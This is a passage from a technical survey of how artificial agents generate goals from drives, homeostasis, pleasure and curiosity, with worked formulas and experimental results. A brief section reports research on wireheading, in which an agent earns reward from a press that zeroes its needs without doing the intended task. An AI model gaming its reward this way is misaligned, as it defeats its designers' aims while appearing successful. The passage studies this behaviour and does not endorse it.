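Another remedy is to use one threshold for starting and a different one for stopping, which engineers call *hysteresis*. *A Structural Simulation Framework for Cognitive Systems* (Saukkio, Plosila and Haghbayan, 2025) describes a simulated pet robot that needs food and play and uses this method. Its hunger rises by 0.01 with every step it moves and falls by 0.1 with every step it spends eating. It starts looking for food when hunger passes 0.7 and normally eats until hunger reaches 0, which takes about seven steps. It can then move for about 70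 steps before it needs to look for food again. If 0.7 were the only threshold, it would stop eating after one step and need food again about ten steps later.

The robot can leave its food early if its hunger is below 0.2 and its drive to play is above 0.8. Saukkio and colleagues ran the simulation for about 2,000 steps, and the robot alternated between eating and playing as they intended. They did not run it with single thresholds, so the simulation does not measure how much switching the second threshold prevents. CLARION's bonus for the goal an agent is already pursuing is also meant to reduce switching.

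### Drives that select events

MADbot's designer had to specify that a low battery calls for recharging and that a rover can recharge at a charging point. SEMLINCS, an architecture for characters in a clone of the game *Super Mario*, learns the second kind of fact for itself. *An Event-Schematic, Cooperative, Cognitive Architecture Plays Super Mario* (Schrodt, Röhm and Butz) describes four drives: to collect coins, make progress through the level, interact with novel objects and keep the character's health at a certain level. *Is it Living?* (Butz, Simonic and colleagues, 2016) describes the motivational system's purpose as homeostasis, although an interest in novel objects has no obvious set point.

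Each drive selects as its goal an event that would satisfy it, such as a rise in the number of coins. To bring that event about, the character needs a rule about what causes it. It learns such rules by constantly predicting what its movements will lead to as it plays. When something important happens that it did not predict, it records the interaction and the circumstances as a rule with a probability. For example, after Mario jumps and hits a block from below and the block breaks, he learns that hitting this kind of block from below while he is large destroys it with a probability of 1.

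Planning has two levels. The upper level uses the rules to find a series of interactions that should end in the desired event. It also simulates how these interactions would change which places and objects the character can reach. If a coin lies behind breakable blocks, the character cannot apply its coin-collecting rule yet, so the planner first simulates breaking a block and then checks whether the coin is reachable. The lower level turns each interaction into keystrokes. After the event happens, the drive that selected it falls and the character selects a new goal.

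Schrodt and colleagues present two tests, in which Mario cooperates with another character, Toad. In the first, Mario had to destroy a block on a ledge too high for him to reach. By jumping onto Toad and off again, he had already learned that Toad could carry him. He planned to climb onto Toad, ride up to the ledge, get off because the two of them together were too tall for a narrow passage, and then break the block. Toad had watched Mario and learned the same rules, so he arrived at the same plan and agreed to it. In the second test, Mario broke a block so that Toad could get a coin.

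A person set the goals in both tests, by voice in Mario's case. The tests therefore provide evidence that a goal can lead to a plan, but little evidence that a drive can lead to a goal. Schrodt and colleagues mention similar behaviour in other scenarios but give no success rates. Learning is also easier in the Mario game than in a house, because interactions in the game have immediate effects nearby. A robot that left a tap running might find the flood an hour later in another room, and SEMLINCS's learning method would not connect the two.

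Learned rules are often uncertain, and that uncertainty can carry over into the goals an agent derives from them. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) describes a simple agent that tries actions at random and discovers that pressing something while a light is on produces food. It holds this rule with a confidence of 0.99 and wants food with a confidence of 0.9. Working backwards, it derives the goal of pressing while the light is on, with a confidence of 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.89. It then sees the light, with a confidence of 0.9, and derives the goal of pressing now, with a confidence of 0.89 × 0.9, or 0.8. After the random trials, the agent kept pressing for food. Each further step would lower the confidence again, so an agent has more reason to trust a short plan than a long one.

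Generating goals is harder when an agent also has to learn the symbols that describe them. *Synthesizing Evolving Symbolic Representations for Autonomous Systems* (2024) describes a curious agent that invents its own symbols as it explores. The agent chooses as its goal a state it has reached before or one at the edge of what it knows, rather than a random combination of symbols, because few combinations describe a situation that can occur. A planner then works out how to reach that state.

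### Where do intermediate goals come from?

A drive usually gives an agent only the last goal in a chain. Fallas Hernández, Martínez Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Generation of Sub-goals for Lifelong Learning in Robots*, studied how a robot could find the earlier goals. The robot had to weigh pieces of fruit and put each one in a basket for good or bad fruit. A drive decreased only when the robot put a piece in the correct basket.

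The robot used two methods. In the first, it learned which situations were a single action away from its goal, such as holding a piece of fruit that the scale had identified as good. Once it could recognise these situations reliably, it made reaching one of them a new goal and worked backwards from there in the same way. In the second, it looked for connections with goals it already had. Earlier, it had made switching on the scale a goal only because the scale's response had been unexpected. It now found that the scale was on in the situations it needed for sorting fruit, so it linked the two goals.

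Fallas Hernández and colleagues compared the methods in a simulator, with ten runs of 750 trials each. Robots that used both methods eventually needed about 5 steps to sort a piece of fruit, while robots that used only the first needed about 11. A robot rewarded for every useful action needed 4. The robots with only the first method got worse around trial 375, when they had fully learned to switch on the scale. Their curiosity about it was satisfied, so they dropped the goal, even though they still needed the scale for sorting. In the robots that used both methods, the goal stayed active because it was linked to sorting.

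The robot discovered these goals itself, but its designers wrote its drives and supplied eight skills, including picking up fruit and placing it on the scale.

### Can an agent revise its motivations?

Most of these systems keep the motivations that their designers gave them. In *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026), a simulated household agent derives its goals from seven values with fixed weights, which the designers think of as its stable personality. The system in *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024) does learn, but only how to select and prioritise goals, using rules from a human trainer. As early as 1995, Morignot and Hayes-Roth proposed an agent that could change its own profile of motivations.

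Franchi, Mutti and Gini (2016), in *From learning to new goal generation in a bioinspired robotic setup*, start with a few fixed instincts and let the robot acquire new interests from them. In one experiment, the robot had an instinct for strongly saturated colours. It sorted what it saw into categories, but only when the sight excited an instinct or an interest it had already acquired. Each category i has an activation yᵢ, which is high when the robot sees something that fits it well, and a weight wᵢ, which the robot updates with the rule:

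new wᵢ = wᵢ + η(yᵢ − wᵢyᵢ²)

Here η is the learning rate. If it is 0.1 and the robot keeps seeing a perfect example of a category, with an activation of 1, the weight rises from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.19, and gradually approaches 1. The robot measures how well a scene satisfies its new interests by taking the largest product of activation and weight. A shape that it first noticed for its colour can thus become interesting in itself, much as CLARION's derived drives grow out of primary ones. Franchi and colleagues report that the robot came to distinguish a particular shape, although none of its instincts referred to it.

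Addison's la VIDA, the design for the stranded robot Alfred, revises its motivations according to how its goals turn out. For each kind of goal, it records the successes and failures and the average effort, frustration and well-being, and it uses this record when it next ranks its goals. Alfred takes up a new goal whenever it has fewer than a set number, which was two in the experiment, rather than waiting for a drive to cross a threshold. It chooses all its goals from a library that Addison wrote by hand.

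Addison compared versions of Alfred with and without the motivation system over 100 runs, with Alfred pursuing up to seven goals at a time. The version with motivations achieved goals of higher total usefulness on average. But the two versions were in different worlds. The one without motivations was at home, where it could only clean, maintain itself and replenish its energy, while the one with motivations was on the island, where it could also cook, farm and explore. Addison had assigned the usefulness of each goal in advance, so the three extra goals might explain the whole difference. Addison calls the results "far from conclusive" and proposes repeating the experiment with many random starting values.

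A motivation can also come from a user while the robot is in service. Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, use language models to turn a spoken or written request into drives. One model questions the user until the user confirms that it has understood the request. A second model divides the request into end states, and a third writes a formula for a drive that should reach zero when the robot achieves each state. For a request to put a red apple on the right-hand side of a table, where positions run from 0 to 1, the formula is:

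drive = max(0, 0.5 − x)

The drive is 0.3 when the apple is at x = 0.2 and zero once the apple is past the middle. The robot still has to discover for itself how to lower the drive.

The full request was to put the red apple on the right and a green one on the left. The models also wrote a drive for holding each apple, which reaches zero only while that apple is in the robot's hand. When the apples are on opposite sides of the table, at least one of these two drives is above zero, so the formulas alone would give the robot a reason to pick up an apple it had already put in the right place.

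Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues tested the method on 45 vague requests, 15 for each of three tasks, and an expert judged the resulting drives. Most failures were in the hardest task, stacking cylinders by size, where 6 of 15 attempts produced invalid drives. The main cause was descriptions that were still ambiguous when they reached the third model. Repeated attempts gave essentially the same drives when the description was clear, but often gave different ones when it was ambiguous. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues suggest that a robot could take such varying results as a sign that it should go back and ask the user. In a separate test, a robot had to put a red cylinder in a box and press a button for help when the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials, it consistently succeeded in three or four steps, close to the fewest possible.

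## How do hunger and other bodily needs choose goals?

Clark Hull's drive reduction theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. It assumes that the body works to keep itself in balance. When the body lacks something, it produces a drive, a state of tension that makes the animal more active without determining what it does. A hungry rat in an unfamiliar cage might sniff, climb and scratch until it happens to press a lever that delivers food. Eating reduces the drive, which strengthens the rat's habit of pressing the lever when hungry.

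*Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (Berto, Costa and colleagues, 2023) builds on Hull's theory but lists cases it handles badly. People with anorexia refuse food their bodies need. The smell of a favourite drink can make someone want it even when they aren't thirsty. People also learn things without reducing any drive.

### Drive as a distance

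Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn Hull's idea into a reward that a learning program can use. Their agent has several internal variables, such as energy and temperature, each with a set point. The drive measures how far the whole body is from its set points:

D = (sum over variables of |set point − present value|ⁿ)^(1/m)

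The designer chooses n and m. If both are 2, the drive is the Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance of ordinary geometry. The reward for an action is the fall in the drive:

reward = D before the action − D after it

Suppose a simulated animal's energy is 0.4 below its set point and its temperature is 0.3 above its set point. Its drive is √(0.4² + 0.3²), or 0.5. A meal that fully restores its energy leaves a drive of 0.3, so the reward for eating is 0.2. Cooling down completely leaves a drive of 0.4, so the reward is only 0.1 and eating is the better goal.

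Once the animal has eaten most of the meal and is only 0.1 short of energy, finishing the meal would earn about 0.02, while cooling down would earn about 0.22. The best goal has changed because the animal's body has changed, even though the food and the shade are where they were before.

The agent can use this only if it knows the state of its body when it acts. In Keramati and Gutkin's scheme, the agent therefore receives its internal variables along with what it senses outside, and it learns that walking to the food is worth more when it is hungry. In this simple version, the agent learns the value of actions and has no explicit goals in the sense that Colas and colleagues require. Keramati and Gutkin also describe a version in which the agent predicts how each option would affect its body and calculates the reward before acting. This comes closer to goal selection because the agent can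 compare eating with cooling down before doing either.

### What is a snack worth?

A snack that supplies 0.1 units of energy gives the overheated animal a reward of about 0.08 when its energy is 0.4 below the set point, and about 0.02 when it is 0.1 below. If the animal is already at its energy set point, the snack takes it past that point and the reward is about -0.02. An agent of this kind can therefore have enough of something, which some researchers think makes such goals safer for people.

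Under the Euclidean formula, food loses value gradually only because the animal is also too hot. If hunger were its only need, the snack's reward would be 0.1 at either level of hunger. To make food lose value gradually even with a single need, Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the shortage, so the snack's reward is 0.07 at a shortage of 0.4 but only 0.01 at 0.1.

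This choice also makes the agent cautious. An animal 0.4 short of energy gets a reward of 0.12 from a guaranteed meal of 0.2. An even chance of a meal of 0.4 or nothing gives it an average reward of 0.08, although the expected amount of food is the same.

One need can also reduce the value of satisfying another. In the Euclidean example, a full meal would give a reward of 0.4 if the animal's temperature were normal, but gives only 0.2 when the animal is 0.3 too hot. Keramati and Gutkin cite animal experiments with a similar pattern, in which hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. CLARION's food drive doesn't show this effect because it doesn't depend on the agent's other needs.

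### Would the agent starve itself to earn more from its meals?

If food is worth more to a hungry agent, it might seem to pay the agent to go hungry first. It doesn't, because every rise in the drive costs as much as the later fall earns, and discounting makes the later fall worth less. Keramati and Gutkin prove the general result for paths that end at the set point. If γ is the discount factor and D₀ is the drive at the start, then:

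total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

The agent cannot change D₀, so it earns the most reward by keeping its drive as low as possible over time. For example, an agent could go from a drive of 0.5 to zero in two steps by passing through a drive of 0.1 or through 0.9, where it might be close to death. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first route earns 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.49, and the second earns −0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.41. Without discounting, both routes would earn 0.5, and the agent would have no reason to avoid the dangerous one.

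An agent also has to survive long enough to learn this. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from their set point with no knowledge and could move their internal state one unit up or down at each trial. Over 1,500 trials, none went more than 61 units from the set point. An agent that acts at random seldom moves in the same direction many times in a row, and when it turns back, it has already learned that its last few steps were harmful. These agents could always raise or lower their internal state, but a robot's battery drains whatever the robot does, so the robot may run out of power before it has learned where to charge.

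### Charging in a hot place

Sometimes an agent can meet one need only by making another worse. *Cognitively-inspired homeostatic architecture can balance conflicting needs in robots* (Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis, 2018) describes a small robot in an arena where the only charging station was in a hot area under a red lamp. The robot failed if it ran out of charge or reached a temperature of 55. Each update under the lamp added 0.3 to its charge and 1.3 to its temperature, so a robot starting at 10 could charge for about 34 updates before overheating.

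The CogSis architecture has a memory that links lamp colours with changes in the robot's body. To decide which need to serve, it simulates a flock of virtual agents that moves between two points of attraction, one for charge and one for temperature. The pull of each point varies with the robot's readings, and the flock's position determines whether the robot approaches the red lamp or moves away from it. The flock tends to keep moving in its current direction, which should stop the robot from switching goals whenever a reading changes slightly.

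The robot failed in 1 of 13 runs with CogSis and in 6 of 13 with fixed thresholds, in runs of up to 29 minutes. The robot was real, but a program simulated its charge and temperature. The fixed thresholds were also a weak comparison, since each need had only one threshold. Stovold and colleagues did not test hysteresis, which uses separate thresholds for starting and stopping.

Newer simulations contain similar conflicts. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026), an agent on a six-by-six grid needs food, water and oxygen. To drink, it has to go underwater, where it loses two levels of oxygen per step. On land it regains only one level per step. Which need it should serve next therefore depends on its levels of all three, and a thirsty agent that is short of oxygen should stay on land for a while.

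*Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (2026) studies how much weight an agent should give each of its readings. One version divides a fixed total of 2.60 among four channels, giving 0.90 to the most pressing need and about 0.57 to each of the others, so the agent still monitors its hunger when thirst has priority.

### What happens when the agent also likes things?

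Food injected into a vein reduces an animal's hunger, but animals do not find it rewarding, which Hull's theory could not explain. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates what food will do for the body from its taste and smell, before digestion, and computes the reward from that estimate. Injected food has no taste, so the estimate is zero. Saccharin is rewarding even though it contains no energy, because it tastes as if it does.

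To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant, T, to the reward for very tasty food. If hunger is the only need and the drive is the square of the shortage, adding T has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the energy in a portion. With T = 0.01 and K = 0.1, the agent behaves as if its set point were 0.05 higher, so it eats too much.

Berto and colleagues tested how an agent would balance such pleasure against need. Their agent, a simplified simulation of a mobile robot, moved around a 20-by-20 grid with four charging stations. Its battery held up to 50 units and had a set point of 30. The stations all supplied the same amount of energy per step in one environment and different amounts in the other. Each station also had a fixed pleasure value, unrelated to the energy it supplied.

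| Station | Energy, same for all | Energy, different | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The reward at each step depended on the current level of the drive, not on how much it had fallen. An agent 10 units below the set point received −10, one at the set point received 1, and one 10 units above received −5. In half of the 12 experiments, the agent also received the pleasure value of the station it was using. Berto and colleagues tried metabolisms that used 0.1, 1 or 3 units of energy per step. They trained each agent for 25,000 episodes and then tested it in 50 more.

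With pleasure included, the agents favoured these stations:

| Energy used per step | Stations supply the same energy | Stations supply different energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | C, which has the most pleasure | A and C |
| 1 | C, then A, then B, in order of pleasure | B and C |
| 3 | whichever is nearest | B, which supplies the most energy |

When all the stations supplied the same energy, pleasure made the slow agent worse at regulating its battery. The charge usually stayed below the set point, whereas without pleasure it had mostly stayed at it. When the stations differed, pleasure helped the slow agent regulate its battery, apparently because station A was pleasant and also supplied energy slowly enough to suit it. The fast agent behaved much the same with or without pleasure. Berto and colleagues conclude that an agent ignores pleasure when its survival is at risk.

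The agent puts survival first largely because of the numbers the designer chose, since no rule in the program requires it. A shortage of 20 units subtracts 20 from the agent's reward at every step, while the most pleasant station adds only 4. Even so, the fast agent's choice of B is puzzling. At station C with 30 units, it would use 3 units and gain 3 at every step, so it would stay at its set point and receive a reward of 5 per step. At B its battery would fill to 50, and its reward would be about −8. It often ran out of energy during training, so it may not have learned the best strategy.

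### A robot that enjoys its drink

Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, studied pleasure in a physical robot, a small humanoid called Nao. It walked around an arena two metres square, looking for red balls that served as food and green balls that served as drink. It had a deficit for each, which rose by 0.4 per second, and it "died" if either reached 100. The robot did not learn. It acted on whichever motivation was stronger, using the formula:

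motivation = deficit + deficit × a × cue

The cue is the apparent size of the nearest ball of the right colour, and a is the weight the robot gives to what it sees. Unlike CLARION's basic formula, this one gives a thirsty robot a reason to look for drink when there is none in sight. The program models pleasure as a hormone that raises a. It releases the hormone when the robot starts to satisfy a need, and the hormone then fades with a half-life of about three seconds.

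Pleasure makes the robot persist with what it is doing. Suppose the robot is drinking, with a thirst of 40 and a hunger of 50. The green ball gives a cue of 1, and no food is in view. If a is 0.1, the robot's motivation to drink is 44, so it leaves to look for food. If pleasure has raised a to 0.5, its motivation to drink is 60, so it keeps drinking.

In one experiment, the arena had six food balls but only two drink balls, and a box blocked the view. Lewis and Cañamero compared a version in which pleasure came only from satisfying a need with two others that added a fixed amount of pleasure, one for eating and the other for drinking, regardless of how nourishing the food or drink was. Each version had ten runs of up to six minutes. Discomfort combines the food and drink deficits on a scale from 0 to 100.

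| Source of pleasure | Deaths in 10 runs | Average discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying needs only | 4 | 57.6 |
| Satisfying needs, plus extra for drinking | 1 | 50.1 |
| Satisfying needs, plus extra for eating | 3 | 52.2 |

The extra pleasure from drinking kept the robot at the drink, the scarce resource, after thirst was no longer its greatest need, so it began its next search with more in reserve. Lewis and Cañamero had not expected that extra pleasure from the plentiful food would also reduce discomfort. They explain that the robot ate more at a time, became thirstier while eating, and then drank more when it found a drink.

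Ten runs are too few to show that pleasure helps the robot survive. If pleasure made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap as large as four deaths versus one about 30 per cent of the time. In another experiment, with food on one side of the box and drink on the other, the robot died in 5 of 10 runs when its pleasure depended on its needs, but in only 2 when its pleasure stayed at a moderate 0.35. At a constant 0.1 it gave up too early and died in 9, and at 0.6 it died in 4. The best amount of pleasure depends on where the food and drink are.

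### Another agent's hunger

An agent that serves only its own needs has no reason to feed anyone else. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated two agents, only one of which could reach food. At each step, that agent could eat the food or pass it to its partner. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and an agent with high energy had a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low at each step unless it ate.

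The agent with the food hardly ever shared it, even when it could observe that its partner was hungry. It learned to share only when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to its own:

D = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

In this simulation, going from low to high energy reduces an agent's drive by about 2.9. Feeding a hungry partner therefore reduces the first agent's drive by about 1.5. If the first agent's own energy is high, passing the food instead of eating it has a 10 per cent chance of raising its drive by 2.9, an average increase of about 0.3. Sharing with a hungry partner therefore lowers its drive on average. Agents that had the shared drive but could not observe their partner's energy passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it. Those that could observe it learned to pass food when the partner was hungry.

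This means a household robot that can sense the cat's hunger would feed the cat only if its designer also made that hunger count towards the robot's drive.

### Can homeostasis explain exploration and long-term aims?

*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* emphasises that a homeostatic agent learns to maximise the sum of its future rewards. The agent can therefore act on a deficit it does not have yet. This partly answers the objection that such an agent should do nothing until a need arises and then do whatever satisfies it soonest, whereas people save for retirement and animals explore when they are well fed.

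Keramati and Gutkin illustrate this with a 1980 experiment in which rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same signal. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the signal but no alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated homeostatic agent learned to do the same, because a small deviation beforehand prevented a larger one afterwards. A household robot could similarly learn to charge when it heard the dishwasher, even with its battery at 70 per cent, if a long evening of cleaning usually followed.

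Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) add in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that such an agent may accept a larger deviation now for greater stability later. They compare this to a fever, which raises the body's temperature above normal but helps it fight an infection.

How far ahead the agent looks depends on the discount factor. At 0.9, a deficit 50 steps away counts for about 0.5 per cent as much as a present one, and at 0.999 it counts for about 95 per cent. But anticipation accounts only for aims that eventually affect one of the agent's internal variables. Yoshida and colleagues mention a proposal that people's financial goals act as set points for money, like set points for food. This extends the theory to saving for retirement, but if any aim can count as a set point, the theory no longer predicts which aims an agent will have.

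Exploration is harder to explain through bodily needs. They give an agent a reason to explore if it has found water but no food, or if it expects to be hungry tomorrow, but not if all its needs are met and its food supply is reliable. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory does not cover rewards from novelty, which have no known set point. Yoshida and colleagues suggest adding curiosity as a separate source of reward.

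Another option is to treat exploration as a need. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), an agent in a small maze of locked doors has three needs that grow over time: to explore, to grasp objects and to open things. Its drive is the sum of their squares. Each view that is new in the current episode reduces the need to explore by 0.1. Ignoring the growth at each step, a new view earns a reward of 0.09 when this need is at 0.5 but only 0.01 when it is at 0.1, so the agent has less incentive to explore until the need grows again.

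The paper is about *wireheading*, in which an agent earns reward without doing what the designer wanted. Its experiments include a press that sets all three needs to zero. If each need were at 0.5, the formula would give that press a reward of 0.75, about eight times the reward for seeing something new.

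## How does curiosity choose goals?

Curiosity can give a household robot something to do even when its battery is full and its floors are clean, because it depends on what the robot still has to learn. The designer has to choose how to measure this as a number, and that choice can determine whether the robot explores the attic, practises opening doors or keeps watching a broken television.

### Measures of curiosity

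*Novelty* is the simplest measure. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes a state's novelty as decreasing with the number of times the agent has visited it. One possible formula is 1 divided by the number of visits, so a room the robot has entered once has a novelty of 1 and one it has entered 50 times has a novelty of 0.02.

*Prediction error* is the distance between what the agent expected to sense and what it then sensed. *Learning progress* is the fall in that error over time:

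learning progress = earlier prediction error − present prediction error

*Competence gain* applies the same idea to success at a task, such as opening a door. Many researchers call this learning progress too.

competence gain = present success rate − earlier success rate

*Empowerment* is the amount of information that an agent's actions carry about what it will observe next. The formula uses entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits:

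empowerment = maximum of [H(next observation) − H(next observation, given the action)]

The first term is the uncertainty about the next observation before anyone knows which action the agent will take, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once they know. The maximum is over all the probabilities the agent could assign to its actions. If each action always has the same effect, the second term is zero, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes. In Belikov's example, an agent in the middle of a grid can move to any of four neighbouring cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corner, if the agent stays put when it moves into a wall, it has three possible outcomes and an empowerment of about 1.6 bits.

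| Measure | What the agent seeks | What a household robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | states it has seldom been in | go into the attic |
| Prediction error | events it predicts badly | watch the cat |
| Learning progress | events it is getting better at predicting | roll a ball and watch where it goes |
| Competence gain | tasks it is getting better at | practise with a door handle |
| Empowerment | positions where its actions have many distinct, predictable effects | stand in the hall, with every door open |

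### The noise trap

Suppose the robot is learning to predict the static on an untuned television (task A), the path of a rolling ball (task B) and the effect of pressing a light switch (task C).

| Task | Earlier error | Present error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, television static | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B, rolling ball | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C, light switch | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

Suppose a robot can either watch static on a screen or learn to predict how a ball moves. If it seeks prediction error, it will keep watching the static, because static is random and the error will never fall. Novelty has a similar weakness, since almost every frame of static is new. If the robot seeks learning progress, it will choose the ball. Once it can predict the ball well, its progress slows and it moves on to something else.

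Learning progress can also mislead. A task that the robot has not yet begun to master shows no progress, so it looks the same as noise. The robot can deal with this by occasionally trying tasks at random. Chance can also create false progress. If the measured error on the static happens to be 0.92 one hour and 0.88 the next, task A seems to show progress of 0.04. The robot can deal with this by averaging over many attempts.

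Belikov describes a way to make novelty and prediction error safer to use. The designer trains a network to infer which action the agent took between two successive observations. Static in the image doesn't help the network do this, because the agent's actions don't affect it, so the network's features mostly describe things the agent can control. The agent then computes its surprise from those features instead of the raw image.

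Another option is to reward *information gain*, the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs about the state of the world. Static reveals almost nothing about the world, so the agent gets little reward for watching it. But each throw of a fair die provides log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information, because the agent learns which face came up. An agent that seeks information gain could therefore keep throwing dice, even though it never gets better at predicting them.

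### The Lego crab

In 2010, little research had compared these motivations on the same robot. Merrick (2010), in *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*, tried several on a roughly crab-shaped Lego robot. It had one motor for its left legs and another for its right, and it could sense the motors' positions and its own tilt and acceleration.

One version sought novelty, which fell when a situation repeated and recovered after the robot had not encountered it for a while. A second sought interest, which was highest at moderate novelty. A third sought competence, which Merrick measured by how well the robot could predict its own rewards. A fourth received random rewards. Each version had five runs of 4,000 steps, or about half an hour.

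Merrick measured the share of time each robot spent repeating a cycle of postures, such as raising and lowering a leg. The three motivated robots did this significantly more than the random one, but did not differ significantly from each other. All three still spent more than half their time exploring. The robots that sought novelty or interest repeated a cycle for a short time and came back to it later, up to three times in all. The one that sought competence tended to repeat each cycle for longer and not return to it.

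None of them learned to walk. An earlier Lego robot had learned to walk with a variant of the competence motivation, but a single motor drove all its legs. Some of the crab's cycles were up to 106 postures long and had no clear function.

Merrick also tried a version of interest that did not penalise very familiar situations. The robot using it never moved, because its starting posture kept a tiny positive value while every posture it had not tried was worth zero. It scored very high on repetition anyway, since holding still counts as a cycle of one posture.

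Novelty worked at least as well as interest, although the robot's sensors were noisy and many researchers expected noise to distract a novelty-seeker. Merrick attributes this to random readings not recurring consistently enough for the robot to learn to seek them. This is reassuring about faulty sensors, but it doesn't rule out the noise trap, because the crab had no equivalent of a television, a lasting source of noise that it could return to at any time.

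### From a reward to a chooser of goals

The crab received rewards but had no explicit goals, so it could not decide to practise something. It also had only one policy, so learning a new cycle could overwrite an old one.

An autotelic agent uses curiosity to choose which goal to practise. It samples a goal, practises it, records its progress and then changes how often it will sample that goal. While it practises, its reward comes from reaching the goal.

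*Know Your Body Through Intrinsic Goals* (2018) gives another reason to make goals explicit. A baby or robot learning to touch different parts of its body may start from the same posture each time, so what it senses cannot determine whether it should reach for its chest or its shoulder.

*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) presents an autotelic agent that controls a simulated robot arm in front of two cubes on a table. The agent has four types of goal: reaching a point with its gripper, pushing a cube to a spot on the table, picking up a cube and placing it at a point in space, and stacking one cube on the other. Each type includes many goals. For example, reaching each point within the gripper's range is a separate goal.

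The agent measures its competence at each type of goal by its success rate in its most recent self-tests. It then compares this with its success rate in an earlier set of tests to get its competence gain, and chooses a type of goal with the probability:

probability = ε ÷ N + (1 − ε) × |gain| ÷ sum of |gain| over all types

Here N is the number of types, and ε is the share of choices that the agent makes at random. The vertical bars mean that the agent ignores whether its success rate rose or fell. If ε is 0.2, the choice might look like this:

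| Type of goal | Earlier success rate | Present success rate | Absolute gain | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 5% |
| Push | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 65% |
| Pick and place | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Stack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |

The agent mostly practises pushing, but it still tries stacking now and then, so it will detect when stacking becomes learnable. If its success at reaching fell to 0.75 while the other rates stayed as they are in the table, the absolute gain for reaching would be 0.20 and the probability of choosing it would rise to about 32 per cent, so the agent would return to practising a skill it was forgetting.

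The algorithm repeats six steps:

1. The agent chooses a type of goal with these probabilities, then picks a particular goal of that type at random, such as pushing the cube to the left edge of the table.
2. It tries to reach the goal and stores what happened in memory.
3. If the attempt was a self-test, as about one in ten are, it records a success or failure and updates its competence, gains and probabilities. During self-tests it leaves out the random movements that it otherwise makes in order to explore.
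4. It picks old experiences to learn from, using the same probabilities. With the figures in the table, about 65 per cent of them would be ones in which the cube it is learning to push had moved, whatever the agent was trying to do at the time. In 80 per cent of cases, it also replaces the original goal with something it actually achieved later in that attempt.
5. It works out what reward it would have received if it had been pursuing the substituted goal: 0 for reaching it and −1 otherwise.
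6. It uses these rewards to update its policy.

The fourth step lets the agent learn from failure. If it tried to push the cube to the left edge of the table but pushed it to the middle instead, it can treat the attempt as a successful example of pushing the cube to the middle.

In the run that Colas and colleagues describe in detail, the agent learned to reach, then push, then pick and place, and finally stack, without being told the order. After about 80,000 attempts, its success at picking and placing dropped for no obvious reason, and the agent practised that skill more until its performance recovered.

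In a more controlled test, Colas and colleagues shifted the agent's perception of one cube partway through training, which spoiled its ability to push that cube. Over ten runs, the curious agent regained 95 per cent of its earlier overall performance in 43,000 attempts on average, against 78,000 for an agent that chose its types of goal at random. They also added up to seven types of impossible goal, which involved cubes that moved randomly out of reach. With all seven, an agent that chooses at random spends only 4 attempts in 11 on goals it can achieve. The curious agent's advantage grew with the number of impossible goals.

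These experiments are good evidence that an agent can use competence gain to allocate its practice well among predefined goals. The designers wrote every type of goal and its test for success, so the agent chose from their list. Its estimates of its ability lagged behind its real ability because it averaged over past tests, and it sometimes kept practising things it had already mastered.

The robot in *Know Your Body Through Intrinsic Goals*, a simulated torso with two arms and 30 touch sensors, formed its own goals. At first it moved its arms at random, and a network grouped the touches into as many as 25 kinds. Each kind became a possible goal. A second network predicted whether the robot would succeed at each goal, and the robot favoured goals for which that prediction had recently been wrong. As the robot became reliable at a goal, the program gradually stopped changing the goal and the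 movement that achieved it. In a typical run of 8,000 trials, the goals came to cover the robot's whole body. The simulation was small, but the designers did not have to specify which places the robot should learn to touch.

### When there are too many goals to test

CURIOUS has only a few types of goal to test, but an agent whose goals are sentences in ordinary language may have thousands. Testing 10,000 goals ten times each would take 100,000 attempts for a single round of estimates. If the agent updated its estimates only for the goals it practised, it would miss the effect of one skill on another, such as when learning to water one plant helps with watering the next. A designer could group similar goals by hand, but a bad grouping would hide differences in ability.

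Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, have a language model estimate the agent's chance of success at each goal. The model learns from the agent's recent attempts, and because it represents goals with similar meanings in similar ways, a success at one also changes its estimates for the others. It keeps older versions of itself, so the agent can calculate:

absolute progress on a goal = |present estimate of success − older estimate of success|

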